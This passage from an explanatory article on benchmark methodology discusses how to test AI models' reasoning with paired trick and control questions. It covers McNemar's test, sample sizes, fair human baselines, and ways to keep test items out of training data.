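Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, use McNemar's test to check whether such a tendency could be due to chance. The test ignores pairs with both right or both wrong. If *t* is the number with only the trick question right and *c* the number with only the control right, then

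*z* = (*t* − *c*) / √(*t* + *c*).

For the fourth solver, *z* is (14 − 4) / √18, or about 2.4. Chance produces a value further from zero than 2 only about 5% of the time, so this solver probably over-activates more often than it misses tricks. With ten or fewer pairs in the two groups combined, an exact calculation is safer. The test also assumes a reasoning solver would make mistakes equally often on both versions, so an edit that makes the controls harder can produce the same result.

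Fifty pairs are enough to expose a strong habit but not to rank similar models. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's selectivity was about 7 points either way with 100 pairs, and would be about 10 with 50.

Gardner and colleagues point out that a bad score on a contrast set can show that a model has failed to learn the right distinction, but a good score cannot confirm that it has learned it. A solver could pass the passport pair by associating "taken" with going in person and "printed" with sending someone, without considering who has to be in the photo. More pairs with different wording would make such a shortcut less likely to work.

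### Test people under the same conditions

A human baseline shows whether the questions are reasonable, but only if people take the same test as the models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the models, and testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took part, how they were recruited, how much time and help they had, and how their test differed from the models'.

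Epoch AI lists the phrase "most realistic answer" in the prompt given to models on SimpleBench. If people took the test without that phrase, they would have one hint fewer, so their scores would not be directly comparable with the models'.

Prior knowledge is harder to equalise between people and models. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight of the 600 answers from people because the person already knew the riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles that the models could recite. This is reasonable for studying what models do with familiar riddles, but the scores on genuine riddles do not compare people and models on equally unfamiliar problems.

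### Keep the questions out of training data

Matched controls no longer protect against memorised answers once both versions of a question are public. Fascendini and colleagues published all 30 of their pairs, so other researchers can check the edits, but future models can learn both sets of answers.

Keeping the questions private prevents this but makes them harder to check. *Simple Bench* reports that PhDs from several fields vetted its private questions. Readers have to trust that vetting, because they can't look for ambiguous questions or unfair answers themselves.

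Another solution is to publish the method and generate new questions for each test. Jiang and colleagues combined names, occupations and events in templates, so that a model might know each part but would not have seen the combination. In a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses, they replaced the horses with other animals and changed the numbers.

For the passport question, a template could combine errands that people must do in person, such as having their fingerprints taken or eyes tested, with errands that someone else can do for them. But every question would then have the same structure, and a model trained on earlier versions could learn which kinds of errand go with which answer. The test therefore needs new templates as well as new words, and people have to check the pairs again each time.
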